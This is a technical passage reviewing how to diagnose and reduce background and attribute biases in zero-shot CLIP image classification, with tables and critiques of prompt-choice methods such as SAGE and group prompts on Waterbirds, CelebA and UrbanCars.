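| Waterbird | bamboo forest 3.61, bamboo 2.85, forest 2.27, woods 2.24, bird −0.09, pond −0.27 |
| Landbird | seagull 3.10, beach 2.45, water 1.51, lake 1.25 |
| Blond | man 1.06, player 0.35, face −0.28, actress −1.63 |

These scores come from classifiers trained on Waterbirds and CelebA, so they don't show what zero-shot CLIP gets wrong on those benchmarks. Kim and colleagues examined zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet and found that it tended to label ants as bees in images with the keyword "flower", and horizontal bars as swings in images with "playground". It also mistook some stethoscopes for pacifiers in images with "baby". This fits Yang and colleagues' result that real pacifiers are harder to recognize when no baby is visible, though Kim and colleagues point out that stethoscopes and pacifiers also look alike.

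The evidence for the score is a reported correlation of −0.95 between a keyword's score and the accuracy on images resembling the keyword. But both numbers are computed from the same similarities between the keyword and the same correctly and incorrectly classified images, so they were almost bound to correlate. A better test used the keywords to assign training images to groups. A classifier trained with these groups reached 90.7% accuracy in the worst Waterbirds group, compared with 89.9% when trained with the true groups.

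The highest-scoring keyword for landbirds is "seagull", which shows a weakness of the method. Seagulls are not landbirds, so either the labels are wrong or the captioning model also mistook a landbird over water for a gull. CLIP may then give the word a high score for the same reason. Kim and colleagues found clear label errors in ImageNet this way, such as bees labelled as flies.

The scoring model also affects which keywords pass the cut-off. Kim and colleagues keep keywords that score above 1.0, which excludes "face" for blond people when CLIP is the scoring model. With another model, BLIP-2, "face" scores 1.46 and would be kept. A keyword is best treated as a suggestion, which the evaluator can check by hand-labelling whether each image in a sample has the attribute, then comparing accuracy with and without it within each class, as with the backgrounds above.

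### Saliency maps

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that seem to matter for a prediction. Yang and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which calculates the map from the network's internal features and from how strongly the class score responds to small changes in them. They measured how well the map for each class overlaps the box around the bird:

$$\text{adjusted overlap} = \frac{\text{overlap of the correct class's map}}{\text{overlap of the correct class's map} + \text{overlap of the other class's map}}$$

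A value of 0.5 means that both maps cover the bird equally well. For the ResNet-50, the results in the worst group, landbirds on water, were:

| Model | Accuracy | Adjusted overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 44.9% | 0.479 |
| Fine-tuned on Waterbirds with CLIP's loss | 77.1% | 0.128 |
| Fine-tuned with Yang and colleagues' method, using background labels | 77.5% | 0.587 |

Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy by 32 points, but the overlap fell sharply. Yang and colleagues argue that a model needs both high accuracy and a good overlap to be right for the right reasons. Yet a model with at least 77% accuracy in all four groups can tell waterbirds from landbirds on the same background, which it could not do from the background alone. The bird must therefore influence most of its predictions, regardless of what the map highlights.

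A bright patch over the lake in a saliency map suggests that the lake matters to the prediction, but a causal test requires changing the lake and classifying the image again, as Dai and Joshi did when they erased the backgrounds.

### Removing parts of the embedding

Researchers can also intervene inside the model. In a vision transformer (ViT), the image embedding is a sum of contributions from many components, mostly attention heads, which combine information from different patches of the image. Peng and colleagues replaced the contributions of all attention layers in ViT-B/16 with their averages, and ImageNet accuracy fell from 68.6% to 0.1%. Replacing the contributions of all the other components instead lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points.

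To remove a set $S$ of components, the evaluator replaces each contribution $c_i$ with its average over the dataset, $\bar c_i$:

$$v' = v - \sum_{i \in S} (c_i - \bar c_i)$$

This removes the variation in the components' contributions across images but leaves the average score unchanged, so a gain in worst-group accuracy is unlikely to be just the effect of a shifted threshold.

Balasubramanian and colleagues ranked the components of a CLIP ViT-B/16 by how closely their output follows words such as "sea", "forest" and "marsh". They removed ten that were strongly related to location but not to birds:

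| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 94.8% | 85.7% |
| Landbird on water | 53.4% | 74.4% |
| Waterbird on land | 50.7% | 74.6% |
| Waterbird on water | 92.0% | 81.4% |

The accuracy gap between backgrounds shrank from 41 to 11 points for landbirds and from 41 to 7 for waterbirds. This is good evidence that the ten components account for much of the background's effect on the label. Accuracy fell on the usual backgrounds, as expected when a helpful clue is removed, although the components may also have contained some information about the birds. Removing ten components at random would show how much of the change is specific to location.

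The idea goes back to *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (2023), which sets the contributions of selected heads to zero. Peng and colleagues applied this method to their four models:

| Model | Worst Waterbirds group, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 34.6% | 38.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | 50.9% | 64.2% |
| ViT-L/14 | 52.5% | 75.3% |
| ViT-H/14 | 41.3% | 48.9% |

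A small gain after removal doesn't rule out reliance on the background. ViT-H/14's small gain is unsurprising given its offset. By the bell-curve estimate, removing the background's effect completely without moving the threshold would raise its accuracy to only about 55%. The same estimate for ViT-B/32 is 66%, so the chosen heads probably miss most of the background's effect in that model.

A smaller gap isn't enough to show success either. On UrbanCars, changing the background lowered ViT-B/16's accuracy by 45 points before the method was applied and by only 7 points after. But the method also reduced accuracy from 82.0% to 58.0% on images where everything matched, and from 70.0% to 52.8% on images where only the object was changed. The lower accuracies are close to guessing, so the method seems to have removed much of the information about the car too. *Debiasing CLIP* (2025) tries to avoid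 this by separating the heads that represent the class from those that represent the spurious attribute.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, removed concepts instead of heads. They rewrote the ViT-B/32 embeddings as combinations of 50 directions and found the closest text descriptions for each. They counted a direction as background, and set it to zero, if its descriptions shared a background but named different birds. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 38.1% to 60.7%. Rebuilding the embeddings from all 50 directions gave 39.0%, so nearly all of the gain came from removing the background directions.

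On CelebA, removing the directions related to eyeglasses hardly changed worst-group accuracy (74.9% with all directions, 75.1% without these), so eyeglasses probably don't cause the errors on hair colour. The experiment doesn't test whether gender does.

### Tracing individual errors

Removing a fixed set of components tests an attribute that someone already suspects. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, looked for unexpected ones. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each embedding as a combination of a few components out of 30,000, many of which respond to one recognisable thing. The effect of component $j$ on the similarity $y$ between an image and a prompt is approximately

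$$R_j \approx a_j\, \frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}$$

where $a_j$ is how strongly the component is active. This estimates how much the similarity would fall if the component were switched off. Dreyer and colleagues checked the estimates by switching off the highest-ranked components, which lowered the similarity faster than the other rankings they tried.

In a case study on skin cancer, a component for reddish backgrounds ranked among the most influential for the label "not melanoma". Adding red to the images to test this lowered accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9% and raised accuracy on other lesions from 68.1% to 82.8%. Red therefore pushes both classes towards "not melanoma", just as water pushes both classes of bird towards one label. The study used a linear classifier trained on the embeddings of a medical CLIP model, so the result doesn't show that zero-shot prompts have the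 same fault, but the recolouring test would work for them too.

Dreyer and colleagues searched ImageNet for images that zero-shot CLIP confidently assigned to the wrong class. They flagged components whose effect was more than three standard deviations above the usual level for that class. They found over 220 failures by manual inspection. Many had causes other than a misleading background, such as writing visible in the image or an ambiguous class name ("crane" can mean a bird or a machine).

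## Choosing class names and templates

A CLIP user can change the prompts but not the encoders. For a given image, the predicted label depends only on the difference between the two prompt embeddings. "A photo of a waterbird" and "a photo of a landbird" differ only in "water" and "land", so the words that distinguish the two birds also name the two backgrounds. "Urban car" and "country car" have the same problem on UrbanCars.

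The text encoder evidently represents "waterbird" as more than a bird plus water. If it didn't, these prompts would sort images by background, but the bird outweighs the background in three of Peng and colleagues' four models. The effect of a background word is also hard to guess, since Dai and Joshi's results imply that "a photo of land" is closer to the waterbird prompt than to the landbird prompt. The only way to find out whether a class name is causing errors is to try another one.

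Class names cause errors even without a misleading background. *Improving Zero-shot Generalization and Robustness of Multi-modal Models* (2022) examined 12,605 ImageNet photographs for which the correct class was among CLIP's five best matches but not first. Some class names were too abstract. For example, CLIP labelled most images of the class "balloon" as airships. Using the more specific name "hot-air balloon" often fixed this. Other names were too specific, such as "tusker", which lacks the word "elephant" and scores lower than "Asian elephant".

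"Waterbird" is abstract in the same way as "balloon", since it covers albatrosses, ducks and pelicans. It is also a compound noun, and Dreyer and colleagues found that compound nouns such as "Egyptian cat" repeatedly led to confident errors on ImageNet. Both are reasons to try species names.

### Species names

Ranasinghe, McKinzie and colleagues (2022), in *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, described the two Waterbirds classes with all 200 species names from CUB, 43 for waterbirds and 157 for landbirds. With an OpenAI CLIP model, the worst group reached 70.1%, far above the usual zero-shot scores. But they also changed how the model classifies an image:

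1. The model computes an embedding for each location in the image, instead of one for the whole image.
2. It compares each location with three categories: waterbird, landbird and background. The first two combine the species names by averaging, and the third uses only the word "background".
3. It ignores all locations that match "background" best.
4. It compares the locations that look most like a waterbird with the waterbird embedding, and those that look most like a landbird with the landbird embedding. The closer match determines the label.

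Ranasinghe and colleagues used the same names and steps for an ordinary CLIP model and for CLIPpy, a variant they designed to keep track of where objects are. Both models were trained on 12 million image-caption pairs.

| Model | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | 99.1% | 90.5% | **70.1%** | 88.3% |
| CLIP, 12 million pairs | 71.7% | **38.8%** | 48.1% | 80.2% |
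| CLIPpy, 12 million pairs | 84.1% | 80.0% | **74.9%** | 76.9% |

The third step may account for much of the high score, because it is meant to remove the lake or forest background before the model classifies the image. But using species names with this procedure doesn't guarantee a good result, since the smaller CLIP model in the second row still misclassifies most landbirds on water. Ranasinghe and colleagues also report that the results vary substantially with the prompts.

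The species names didn't remove the effect of the background either. OpenAI's model was 18 points less accurate for waterbirds on land than on water, and 9 points less accurate for landbirds on water than on land. This is unsurprising, as most captioned photographs of mallards presumably show water. Some landbirds even have names that refer to water or wet places, such as the Northern Waterthrush, the Seaside Sparrow and the Marsh Wren.

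Species names can also lower the measured accuracy because a model that correctly recognises the Eastern Towhee and the other possibly mislabelled landbirds may be marked wrong.

### Combining a list of names

An evaluator who replaces one class name with a list must decide how to combine many similarities into one. The simplest rule is to take the highest similarity in each list, but this favours the longer list, which has more chances of a high similarity by luck. Suppose the similarities of an image to all 200 species names vary independently around 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.02. The highest of the 157 landbird similarities will then be about 0.01 higher on average than the highest of the 43 waterbird similarities. Real similarities are not independent, so the actual advantage may be smaller, but 0.01 is enough to change many labels.

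Averaging avoids this problem but raises another. Let $\bar u_c$ be the average of the $K_c$ prompt embeddings $u_{c,k}$ for class $c$. The evaluator can use either of these as the similarity to the class:

$$v \cdot \bar u_c = \frac{1}{K_c}\sum_{k=1}^{K_c} v \cdot u_{c,k} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{v \cdot \bar u_c}{\lVert \bar u_c \rVert}$$

When a class has several names, one rule scores it by the average of the image's similarities to those names. A second rule also divides that average by the length of the average embedding, which is shorter when the names are more varied. If both classes have an average similarity of 0.25 but the lengths are 0.85 for waterbirds and 0.80 for landbirds (invented numbers), the second rule gives 0.294 and 0.313. The landbirds score almost 0.02 higher because their names are more varied. Neither rule is wrong, but two evaluators with the same list can get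 different scores if they use different rules.

### Hair colours and car types

On CelebA, the difficulty is that the "non-blond" class has no natural name. *SAGE* uses the fixed prompt "person with dark hair", which doesn't describe people with red or grey hair, or bald people. Sarridis and colleagues instead used eight prompts for this class, from their list of hair colours and baldness, and four for the blond class, such as "platinum blonde".

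With OpenAI's ViT-B/32, worst-group accuracy was 75.8% with these lists and 68.9% with the fixed prompt in *SAGE*. The lists plausibly helped, because better coverage of the non-blond class should lead the model to label fewer of its members as blond. But the template and the words for blond hair also changed, so the lists may not explain the whole difference. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues reported 78.9% for the same architecture, apparently with one plain prompt per class, so a list isn't necessary for a high score.

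The worst-group accuracy of 75.8% cannot be the accuracy on the 180 blond men, because 136 correct predictions give 75.6% and 137 give 76.1%. Blond men were therefore not the worst group for this model when the lists were used.

For UrbanCars, Sarridis and colleagues avoided the words "urban" and "country" so that the prompts wouldn't describe the background. They used "compact", "sports" and "sedan" for urban cars and "truck", "jeep" and "pickup" for country cars, in the template "a photo of a ... car". These words don't match the benchmark's classes exactly. The benchmark's country cars include vans, which aren't on the list, and the Aston Martin convertible, which "sports" describes best.

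They report scores only for these subtypes, but the results are much higher than those of Peng and colleagues, who tested the same four architectures with the same training data. Worst-group accuracy cannot exceed the accuracy on any combination of groups, so Peng and colleagues' results for images where only the background conflicts with the car set an upper limit:

| Model, trained on LAION-2B | Sarridis and colleagues, worst group | Peng and colleagues, upper limit for the worst group |
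|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 66.0% | 36.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | 67.2% | 37.2% |
| ViT-L/14 | 72.8% | 32.8% |
| ViT-H/14 | 48.8% | 34.4% |

The differences of 14 to 40 points are too large to be sampling error. If Peng and colleagues named the classes "urban car" and "country car", the class names could explain much of the difference. But the test images may also differ.

None of these comparisons isolates the class name:

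| Comparison | Same model? | Same images? | What else differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: "waterbird" and species names | No | Yes | The classification procedure |
| CelebA: "dark hair" and lists of colours | Probably | Yes | The template and the words for "blond" |
| UrbanCars: the two sets of scores above | Probably | Uncertain | Possibly the templates |

An evaluator can test the effect of class names with little compute by changing them while keeping the checkpoint, images, template and combining rule fixed, then comparing the predictions image by image.

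### The class name outweighs the description

Another approach is to keep the class name and add a description, such as "a waterbird, which has webbed feet". Experiments on ImageNet that hold the model and images fixed suggest that this changes little.

Gare, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names*, tested short descriptions that the language model GPT-3 had written for each class. They used CLIP with a ResNet-50 encoder and measured accuracy with the class name, the descriptions, or both:

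| Prompt | ImageNet | Sketches of ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 55.3% | 31.6% |
| Class name and descriptions | 59.5% | 33.8% |
| Descriptions only | 15.5% | 9.6% |

Adding descriptions to the class name raised accuracy on ImageNet by 4 points, while removing the class name lowered it by 44. The 4-point gain may depend little on the descriptions' content. Gare and colleagues cite an earlier finding that random words work just as well when the class name is present. Averaging over several prompts seems to help regardless of which words are added.

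The descriptions are somewhat informative, since 15.5% accuracy is far above the 0.1% expected from random guessing among 1,000 classes. But many descriptions fit several classes, and some don't fit the images. For example, GPT-3 describes strawberries as red, but every strawberry in the sketches is colourless.

In *Investigating the Role of Attribute Context in Vision-Language Models for Object Recognition*, Buettner and Kovashka (2023) tested whether the descriptions have to be true. They used a CLIP ViT-B/32 and ImageNetV2, a newer test set for the ImageNet classes. When each class had a list of short descriptions, removing the adjectives or replacing them with random ones barely changed accuracy. With one longer sentence per class, random adjectives lowered accuracy by 4.1 points. Replacing the class name with "an object" lowered it by up to 40.5 points.

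If CLIP hardly responds when the text describes a toucan as pink, mentioning a bird's feet in the prompt probably won't make it rely much more on them. A description added to both prompts also largely cancels when we subtract one embedding from the other. Added words can still change a score, as any change of template can, but a higher score doesn't show that the model now uses the feature they describe. Background words are a separate case. Kim and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by adding keywords such as "ocean" to the prompts.

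Removing the class name would eliminate "water" and "land", but it greatly reduced accuracy on ImageNet. The drop might be smaller on Waterbirds, which has only two classes that a few visible features could separate. Neither study tested this.

Gare and colleagues did get better results without class names by keeping, for each class, the attributes that best matched its labelled training images. Accuracy rose from 15.5% to 19.4% with attributes from the same GPT-3 descriptions, to 23.8% with a larger pool, and to 45.5% without the limit of five attributes per class. The last figure required 16 labelled images per class, so the method is no longer zero-shot. Choosing attributes this way could also make the classifier rely on the background again. If most of the labelled ducks are on lakes, "floating" may match them better than "webbed feet".

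### Why the template matters

The template is the same for both classes, so one might expect it to have no effect. Suppose that a prompt embedding were simply the sum of a template part $a$ and a class-name part $b_c$. The difference between the two prompts would then be

$$(a + b_W) - (a + b_L) = b_W - b_L$$

and every template would give the same labels. But CLIP divides each embedding by its length, so the score is actually

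$$s = \frac{v \cdot (a + b_W)}{n_W} - \frac{v \cdot (a + b_L)}{n_L}$$

where $n_W$ and $n_L$ are the two lengths. Unless these are equal, a term $(v \cdot a)\,(1/n_W - 1/n_L)$ remains. If the template fits all the photographs about equally well, this term is nearly constant and acts as an offset that favours one class. Real text encoders don't simply add the parts either, since a word in the template can change the meaning of the class name.

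A small offset can change worst-group accuracy considerably. Under the bell-curve conversion used earlier, a shift of a third of a standard deviation raises a group's accuracy from 27.6% to 39.6%, which is the difference between the fixed and random templates for ViT-L/14 in *SAGE*. Templates may therefore affect published scores partly by moving the threshold, which can also lower accuracy on the groups of the other class.

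Some models are far more sensitive to the template. *Hyper3-CLIP* (2026) compared short templates such as "flowers : ..." with "a photo of a ..." on datasets of food, birds and flowers. On one of them, the new model's accuracy rose from 3.26% to 42.11% with the longer template. The suggested reason is that the model trained on longer phrases and handles very short ones badly. These figures are average accuracy, but a failure this large would also affect worst-group accuracy.

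### Averaging 80 templates

The most common way to avoid depending on one template is to average over the 80 templates that researchers originally used for ImageNet. For each class, the evaluator inserts the class name into all 80 templates and averages the similarities or the embeddings. The evaluator can compute the averaged text embeddings once and reuse them for every image, so classification is as fast as with one template.

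The list suits ImageNet better than Waterbirds. Of the 80 templates in *SAGE*, 34 describe something other than an ordinary photograph, such as an origami figure, a tattoo, a plush toy or a scene in a video game. The other 46 vary the photograph, as in "a blurry photo of a ...", or its subject, as in "a photo of a small ...". None of the 80 is specific to birds or hair.

Averaging reduces the influence of any single odd template, but it doesn't remove an error that all 80 share. If every template contains "waterbird", the word "water" still influences the average. In *SAGE*, the average scored lower than the single fixed prompt on Waterbirds for three of the five models.

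Averaging can also affect comparisons between models. When Sarridis and colleagues repeated their study of 194 models with the 80 templates, the rank correlation between model size and worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars rose from 0.05 to 0.19. Both correlations are low, but with 194 models only the second is clearly different from zero.

### How SAGE chooses a template

*SAGE* proposes choosing a separate template for each image, without labels or knowledge of the spurious attribute. For image $n$ and template $j$, the separation score is the highest similarity to any class minus the lowest:

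$$\sigma_j^n = \max_i \frac{v_n \cdot u_i^j}{\lVert v_n\rVert\,\lVert u_i^j\rVert} - \min_i \frac{v_n \cdot u_i^j}{\lVert v_n\rVert\,\lVert u_i^j\rVert}$$

where $v_n$ is the image embedding and $u_i^j$ is the embedding of class $i$'s prompt with template $j$. The method computes this for all 80 templates, keeps the $K$ templates with the highest separation, and averages their similarities. The default is $K = 1$, so a single template determines the label, while $K = 80$ is the ordinary average.

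With two classes, the separation is the absolute value of the score $s$. SAGE therefore outputs the label from the template with the largest $|s|$, whether or not that label is correct. Its choice of template can affect the label only when the 80 templates disagree on an image.

These are the worst-group accuracies with each way of choosing the template. The random column is the mean of three draws.

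| Model | Fixed prompt | Average of 80 | Random | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Waterbirds** | | | | |
| ResNet-50 | 41.0% | **48.4%** | 45.8% | 41.3% |
| ViT-B/32 | 27.5% | 23.5% | 34.2% | **46.0%** |
| ViT-L/14 | 27.6% | 33.3% | 39.6% | **47.8%** |
| ALIGN | **50.0%** | 46.1% | 46.6% | 47.0% |
| AltCLIP | 37.2% | 29.6% | 34.1% | **42.6%** |
| **CelebA** | | | | |
| ResNet-50 | 75.2% | 70.5% | 68.1% | **77.5%** |
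| ViT-B/32 | 68.9% | 67.6% | 69.1% | **76.0%** |
| ViT-L/14 | 74.0% | 75.5% | 80.4% | **83.9%** |
| ALIGN | 78.2% | 74.4% | 76.7% | **82.3%** |
| AltCLIP | 80.2% | 78.1% | 80.0% | **83.3%** |

SAGE beats both averaging and random choice in nine of the ten rows. The exception is ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, where averaging is 7 points better than SAGE and a random template is 4 to 5 points better. For ALIGN on Waterbirds, SAGE beats the other two by less than a point, and the fixed prompt beats all three. Some of SAGE's gains come with lower average accuracy. For ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds, average accuracy is 90.2% with SAGE and 93.2% with the 80-template average.

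The comparison with the fixed prompt is harder to interpret on CelebA. The fixed prompts use "dark hair" and "blond hair", but *SAGE* lists "not blond" and "blond" as the class labels to insert into the templates. If the other three columns use these labels, they differ from the fixed prompt in both class names and template. Those three columns can still be compared with one another.

*SAGE* also reports gains over the fixed prompt on two other datasets, from 75.5% to 81.9% on PACS and from 23.0% to 33.8% on VLCS, averaged over the five models. The fixed prompts for these datasets were class names without a template, so part of the gain may come from using a template at all. The comparison with averaging and random choice covers only Waterbirds and CelebA.

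### The theorem behind SAGE

The theoretical argument considers an image $v$ of class 2 with a misleading background, such as a waterbird in a forest. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the text embeddings of the two classes, with "landbird" as class 1, and let $u_s$ stand for the forest in the text. *SAGE* defines a "multimodal spurious bias" as a situation in which the forest is nearly certain given the image and also nearly certain given the word "landbird". In symbols, $p(u_s \mid v) \approx 1$ and $p(u_s \mid u_1) \approx 1$. The theorem is that the model then favours the wrong class:

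$$\frac{p(u_1 \mid v)}{p(u_2 \mid v)} \approx \frac{p(u_s \mid u_1)\,p(u_1)}{p(u_2 \mid v)} > 1$$

The proof gets the inequality by assuming $p(u_2 \mid v) \approx 0$. This already means that the model rejects the correct class, so the theorem assumes most of its conclusion. The numerator also relies on the class text being independent of the image, in which case the model would give "landbird" the same probability for every photograph.

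The step from the theorem to the separation score is a bigger problem. *SAGE* argues that a biased template makes the two classes almost equally likely, so a wide separation indicates a less biased template. In the theorem, though, the biased model gives the correct class a probability near zero and the wrong class a much higher one, which is also a wide separation. Under the theorem's assumptions, selecting templates by this score could therefore favor biased ones.

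### When a wide separation comes from the background

The invented scores below show when the method works and when it fails. They are for the mallard in bamboo with three templates, and each score is split into a part for the bird and a part for the background. A positive score means "waterbird".

| Template | Bird | Background | Score | Separation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.010 | −0.028 | −0.018 | 0.018 | Landbird |
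| B | +0.012 | −0.014 | −0.002 | 0.002 | Landbird |
| C | +0.014 | −0.006 | +0.008 | 0.008 | Waterbird |

If only B and C are available, SAGE picks C and gets the correct label. With template B, the effects of the bird and the background nearly cancel, so the separation is small, as expected from the argument for SAGE. If A is also available, SAGE picks A, whose wide separation comes from the bamboo.

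The separation can also be wide for reasons unrelated to the image. A template with a large offset towards "landbird" has a wide separation on most images and could be chosen for nearly all of them. Subtracting each template's average score over a set of unlabelled images would remove such offsets, but *SAGE* doesn't do this.

The evidence for the separation score itself comes from CelebA, where templates with higher scores tended to have higher worst-group accuracy with all five models. But many CelebA errors seem to come from labelling too many non-blond people as blond, so these templates might do better because they set a better threshold between the two classes. The correlation doesn't show that choosing templates by their score avoids those that make CLIP rely on a background such as a forest or a lake.

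The ResNet-50 result fits the suspicion about the background. In Yang and colleagues' figures, this architecture had almost no offset but a strong background effect, so its widest separations may often come from the background. One model is weak evidence, though, and the large gain for ViT-B/32 shows that the method can also work well on Waterbirds.

In practice, the choice of template depends little on the individual image. *SAGE* reports that, within each dataset, one template is chosen far more often than any other. For ViT-B/32 on Waterbirds, it is "a bright photo of a ...". The paper's proposed explanation is that "bright" is unrelated to the background, but this is debatable because a lake is usually brighter than a bamboo forest.

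If SAGE's result depends mostly on one template, the fair comparison is with the worst-group accuracy of each of the 80 templates alone. Three random draws give only a rough idea of the range of those accuracies. If SAGE's template ranked near the top for most models, the score would be useful even without a sound theory.

The default of $K = 1$ also came from comparing worst-group accuracy for several values of $K$ on the benchmarks, although ResNet-50 did best on Waterbirds with $K = 5$. Choosing the default this way makes the published results slightly optimistic.

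*Investigating the Limitation of CLIP Models* (2023) uses a margin for each class to find the classes that CLIP confuses most, and then gives better prompts more weight. For a model with 64.1% overall accuracy on ImageNet, the method raised accuracy on the ten worst classes from 0% to 5.2%. A margin for a whole class can still hide a weak group, because many waterbirds on water can outweigh a few on land.

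### A procedure for choosing prompts

An evaluator who tries many prompts and keeps the best one will overestimate the model's accuracy. Suppose 80 templates all had a true accuracy of 40% on waterbirds on land. With 642 test images and independent errors, the best template would score almost 45% by luck. The templates are tested on the same images, so their errors overlap and the real effect is smaller.

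The following procedure avoids this bias and shows how much the wording matters:

1. **Write the class names before looking at any scores.** Include the benchmark's own names and at least one version without the background words, such as a list of species. For wildlife photographs, use words that people would put in a caption, such as "duck", "gull" or "woodpecker". Check for names with a second meaning, such as "cardinal".
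2. **Choose a few templates that suit the images.** "A photo of a ..." and "a close-up photo of a ..." are reasonable for birds. Add the 80-template average for comparison with published results.
3. **Fix the rule for combining prompts.** State whether it averages similarities or embeddings, and whether it divides the average embedding by its length.
4. **Test every combination of class names and templates.** With three sets of names and four templates, this gives 12 scores per model. Differences between templates with the same names show the effect of the template, and the reverse shows the effect of the names.
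5. **Report the lowest, median and highest worst-group accuracy,** and say which group is worst in each case. For ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds, the results in *SAGE* would read "28% to 48%, depending on the template", which is more informative than any one of the four figures.
6. **If the application needs a single prompt, choose it on validation images.** The Waterbirds validation set has only about 133 waterbirds on land, so an accuracy of 40% there has a standard error of about 4 points. It can rule out a bad prompt but can't reliably rank 80 similar ones. Without labelled validation images, pick the plainest wording in advance.

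The evaluator should choose the class names and templates without using the test groups. If the evaluator changes the wording after seeing the test results, the new prompt needs to be tested on new images.

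## Mentioning the background or attribute in the prompt

CLIP can mistake a mallard for a landbird when the background is a forest. Mentioning the forest in the prompt might prevent this, but published results conflict on whether it helps. On Waterbirds, Hasanebrahimi and colleagues found that naming the background raised ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy from 35% to 50% but lowered ViT-L/14's from 32% to 10%.

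One reason for the conflict is that researchers use four different procedures:

- **Best match.** Write a group prompt for each combination of class and background, such as "a photo of a waterbird in land", and output the class of the closest one.
- **Averaging.** Average each class's prompts over the backgrounds and compare the image with the two averages.
- **Inferring first.** Estimate the background from the image, then compare prompts that name that background.
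- **Ignoring.** Add an instruction to disregard the background.

The first three can give different labels from the same prompts. Suppose a mallard in bamboo has these similarities (all invented):

| Class | "in land" | "in water" | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 0.262 | 0.250 | 0.262 | 0.256 |
| Landbird | 0.270 | 0.236 | 0.270 | 0.253 |

The best match is "a photo of a landbird in land", so the output is wrong. Averaging gives the correct label, "waterbird". Inferring the background first and comparing only the two land prompts gives "landbird", which is also wrong.

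### What the added words can change

The embedding of a group prompt for class $c$ and background $a$ can be split into three parts:

$$u_{c,a} = b_c + z_a + r_{c,a}$$

Here $b_c$ comes from the class name, $z_a$ from the background words, and $r_{c,a}$ from their combination. If $r_{c,a}$ were zero and all embeddings had the same length before scaling, the background words would add the same amount to every class's score, as a template does. Best match, averaging, and inferring the background first would then all give the same labels as plain prompts.

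Naming the background therefore doesn't automatically remove its influence. In the earlier invented example, bamboo contributed −0.028 to the mallard's score because the two class names differ in their similarity to bamboo. Adding "in a forest" to both prompts raises both similarities but leaves the −0.028 unchanged. That contribution shrinks only if the text encoder associates "a waterbird in a forest" with water less strongly than it does "a waterbird". Bamboo would then contribute about equally to both classes, and the two contributions would cancel.

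A mismatched description can do harm. If the closest waterbird prompt names water and the closest landbird prompt names land, the score contains the extra term $v \cdot (z_{\text{water}} - z_{\text{land}})$, which compares the backgrounds directly. Peng and colleagues similarly argue that an accurate scene word cancels the background's effect, while a mismatched one cancels only part of it and may add a new bias. They derive this from a causal model and do not test it separately.

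### Group prompts with the best match

*Clarify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool for correcting classifiers with written feedback. For comparison, it lists group-prompt results from two earlier papers, taking the ResNet-50 figures from Zhang and Ré and the others from the ROBOSHOT paper. The table gives worst-group accuracy first and average accuracy second. All these baselines presumably use the best match.

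| Model | Waterbirds, plain | Waterbirds, group prompts | CelebA, plain | CelebA, group prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hasanebrahimi and colleagues** | | | | |
| ViT-B/32 | 41.4 / 68.5 | 43.5 / 66.8 | 78.9 / 84.3 | 74.9 / 80.4 |
| ViT-L/14 | 31.9 / 83.7 | 10.4 / 56.1 | 73.4 / 81.2 | 68.9 / 77.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 35.4 / 80.6 | 49.8 / 71.0 | 69.7 / 81.6 | 70.6 / 79.5 |
| **Lee and colleagues** | | | | |
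| ViT-L/14 | 27.3 / 88.7 | 10.4 / 70.7 | 74.3 / 80.6 | 68.9 / 77.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 36.6 / 92.2 | 55.9 / 87.8 | 74.0 / 81.9 | 70.8 / 82.6 |
| ALIGN | 50.3 / 72.0 | 5.8 / 72.5 | 77.2 / 81.8 | 67.4 / 78.3 |
| AltCLIP | 35.8 / 90.1 | 29.4 / 82.4 | 79.7 / 82.3 | 79.0 / 82.3 |

On CelebA, naming the gender lowered worst-group accuracy in six of the seven rows. On Waterbirds, naming the background changed it by anywhere from a gain of 19 points to a loss of 45. Group prompts also lowered worst-group accuracy on two other benchmarks that Hasanebrahimi and colleagues tested. It fell from 18.1% to 8.8% on satellite images when the prompt named the continent, and from 44.8% to 27.6% on chest X-rays when the prompt named the patient's sex. The X-ray figures are consistent with 13 and 8 correct answers out of only 29, so that drop is less certain.

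The gain for ResNet-50 may come mostly from a shifted threshold. Its worst group with plain prompts was one of the two waterbird groups. That group's accuracy rose and the average fell, as would happen if the threshold shifted to favour "waterbird", because 78% of the test images show landbirds.

A single shifted threshold cannot explain the collapse of ViT-L/14, because accuracy fell in both classes. If the averages are test averages, as seems likely, plain prompts labelled at least 79% of landbirds correctly, while group prompts labelled at most 69% correctly. Accuracy also fell in one of the waterbird groups, because the worst-group figure of 10.44% matches 67 correct out of the 642 images in a waterbird group but no whole number out of the 2,255 in a landbird group.

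Using four prompts, however, can shift more than one threshold. CLIP classifies land images mainly by comparing the two land prompts, and water images mainly by comparing the two water prompts. If one pair favours "landbird" and the other favours "waterbird", both classes can lose accuracy.

Another result from Hasanebrahimi and colleagues supports this explanation. They subtracted the average embedding from the images and the texts, which removes each prompt's average similarity to the images. After this change, worst-group accuracy for ViT-L/14 was 66.5% with group prompts and 53.7% with plain ones. Group prompts also beat plain prompts by about 12 points with ViT-B/32 and 13 points with ResNet-50. So the group prompts contain useful information, but unequal offsets can hide it when the closest prompt decides the label.

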